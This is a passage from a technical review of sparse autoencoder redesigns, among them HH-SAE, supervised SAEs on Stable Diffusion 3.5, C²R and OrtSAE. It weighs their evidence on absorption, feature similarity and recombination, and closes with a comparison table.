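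The linear part of this gain is hard to credit to composition. A plain decoder already computes a weighted sum of feature strengths, so it could absorb a second weighted sum of the same strengths by changing its weights. The multiplying component is more relevant to schemata, but Claflin could not say what its parts mean. Judging by the texts that activated them most strongly, they seemed to respond mainly to punctuation and words such as "that". One part did affect formal and emotional vocabulary non-additively, but Claflin had selected it from 7,500 because it responded strongly to those categories.

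### Motifs over atoms

Another way to represent a combination is to learn a second layer of features that describe which first-layer features go together. *HH-SAE* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second-layer features motifs and the first-layer features atoms. These atoms are learned features, not the hypothesised atoms of a model.

Their autoencoder first uses a small set of always-active numbers to reconstruct the common background of the data. It subtracts this background, represents the rest with sparse atoms, and then represents the pattern of atoms with a smaller set of motifs. If z is the vector of atom strengths and ẑ is what the motifs predict for it, the loss is

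L = reconstruction error + λₛ‖background‖² + α(1 − cos(z, ẑ)) + β(‖z‖ − ‖ẑ‖)² + sparsity penalties

The α and β terms require the motifs to predict the right pattern of atoms at the right overall strength. In card payment data, one motif combined frequent transactions, unusual distances, mismatched addresses and a pattern over time.

The experiments used medical and payment records instead of neural network activations, and did not include a plain SAE. Training also used labels to give rare cases more weight. The table shows how well each layer helped a classifier identify rare heart conditions and fraud in mobile payments. For the fraud task, the autoencoder had trained on web payments. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

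| Information used | Heart conditions | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.613 | 0.873 |
| Atoms | 0.608 | 0.812 |
| Motifs | 0.538 | 0.873 |
| Background and atoms | 0.631 | 0.916 |

The background and the atoms, without the motifs, gave the best result on both tasks. However, artificial patient records made by strengthening groups of motifs improved a detector's score for rare conditions from 0.0213 to 0.0234, while three other generators did not improve it. The motifs may therefore capture useful combinations, but each is still a weighted list of atoms. A "visit" motif could show that people, a home and a day go together without showing who lives in the home.

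### Naming the concepts in advance

A researcher who already knows which concepts a schema needs can build the dictionary around them instead of having to discover them. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders as unconstrained feature models for semantic composition* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) gives each named concept its own block of ten numbers. It applies this method to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates images from written prompts.

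For each of about 1,500 prompts, they knew which concepts it contained, such as blond hair, blue eyes or sitting in a car. They filled in the blocks for those concepts and set all the others to zero. A concept has the same ten numbers in every prompt. Training adjusted these numbers and a decoder matrix W to minimise

L = ‖X − Wσ(Y)‖

where X contains the model's vectors for the prompts, Y contains the blocks and σ is a function such as ReLU. There is no encoder and no sparsity penalty, because the labels already determine which blocks are active.

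Since a concept's ten numbers never change and the decoder is linear, its block always adds the same vector to the reconstruction. The method therefore amounts to finding one fixed vector for each concept so that the vectors' sums fit the prompts as closely as possible. This guarantees that each concept makes the same contribution everywhere, but it also means that no block, however long, can represent different shades of blond or different times on Tuesday.

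To test recombination, El Harzli and colleagues left some combinations out of the training prompts. In certain settings, for example, no training prompt described a character with blond hair and blue eyes. They then replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair and generated images. They inspected just over 50 images and found the right hair colour in all of them, though other parts of the image sometimes changed.

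Most of the other redesigns lack a direct test of new combinations like this one, but the test is modest. El Harzli and colleagues themselves judged the images, did not compare their method with a plain SAE, and acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case. Stable Diffusion's training data probably included many people with blond hair and blue eyes, so the combination was new only to the dictionary. The method needs little computation (training took about 12 minutes on one graphics processor), but it requires a list of concepts and labelled examples, so it can't find unlisted concepts.

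### Does a better score mean better parts?

C²R and OrtSAE both penalise similar directions during training, so their low similarity scores mostly confirm that the penalty worked. A low score doesn't show that features are basic parts, because a dictionary could have a similarity of zero if it contained "Tuesday visit" and "Thursday meeting" but had no separate features for "Tuesday", "Thursday", "visit" or "meeting".

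Some similarity is also worth keeping. On a circle of seven days, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and Engels and colleagues used such similarities to find the days in a dictionary. Penalising the similarity between "Monday" and "Tuesday" treats a relation between two values as redundancy. Jin and colleagues acknowledge more generally that C²R may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions.

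Absorption is a better measure for schemata, because a general feature with gaps breaks the rules that depend on it. But a dictionary can improve on absorption while getting worse in other ways. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of features instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell from 5.9 to 2.6 percent, but average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.57, well above the plain SAE's 0.33, and the reconstructions preserved predictions less well. Another variant, which applied the penalty without regard to similarity, had the highest interpretability score (0.987), but its score for preserving predictions fell from 0.963 to 0.844, so features can be easy to describe and still omit much of what the model uses.

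Tests that change a model's activations offer a more independent check. Jin and colleagues used two such tests from Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark. The first measures whether removing selected features eliminates a misleading association that a classifier has learned. The second measures whether changing the features for one concept leaves other concepts unchanged. Higher scores are better on both.

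| SAE | Removing a misleading association | Changing one concept |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| OrtSAE | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C²R | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka | 0.117 | 0.037 |

These four SAEs rank in the same order here as on absorption, but in a different order on similarity. This is some evidence that reducing absorption produces more useful features, and that reducing similarity is less important. The evidence comes from a few SAEs for one layer of one model, and neither test involves new combinations or roles.

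### The redesigns and the five tests

In the table below, "open" means that the experiments described above do not settle the question. Most of those experiments test whether a feature makes the same contribution in every context, so the entries in the other columns depend largely on what each design can represent.

| Design | Stable identity | Same contribution | Internal relations | Recombination | Slot assignment | Main cost |
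|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | not guaranteed | less absorption | general to specific, without explicit links | open | no | several reconstructions per step, sometimes slightly worse predictions |
| Tree SAE | open | less absorption | explicit links from parent to child | open | no | many inactive features, one parent each |
| Matching pursuit | open | more absorption | open | open | no | slower encoding |
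| C²R | open | less absorption | may separate similar values | open | no | a little extra computation |
| Bilinear | subspaces recur, units differ | open | keeps curved shapes together | open | no | loses the sign, error not comparable |
| PolySAE | open | changes by an explicit rule | interactions between features | open | no, products ignore order | about 3% more parameters in GPT-2 |
| Feature integration | open | changes with other features | interactions that are hard to interpret | open | no, products ignore order | about a third of all parameters |
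| HH-SAE | open | open | lists of atoms that go together | open | no | extra layers and labels for rare cases |
| Supervised SAE | labels fix each concept's identity | fixed by design | none between concepts | passed a small informal test | only if someone labels the roles | a concept list and labelled examples |
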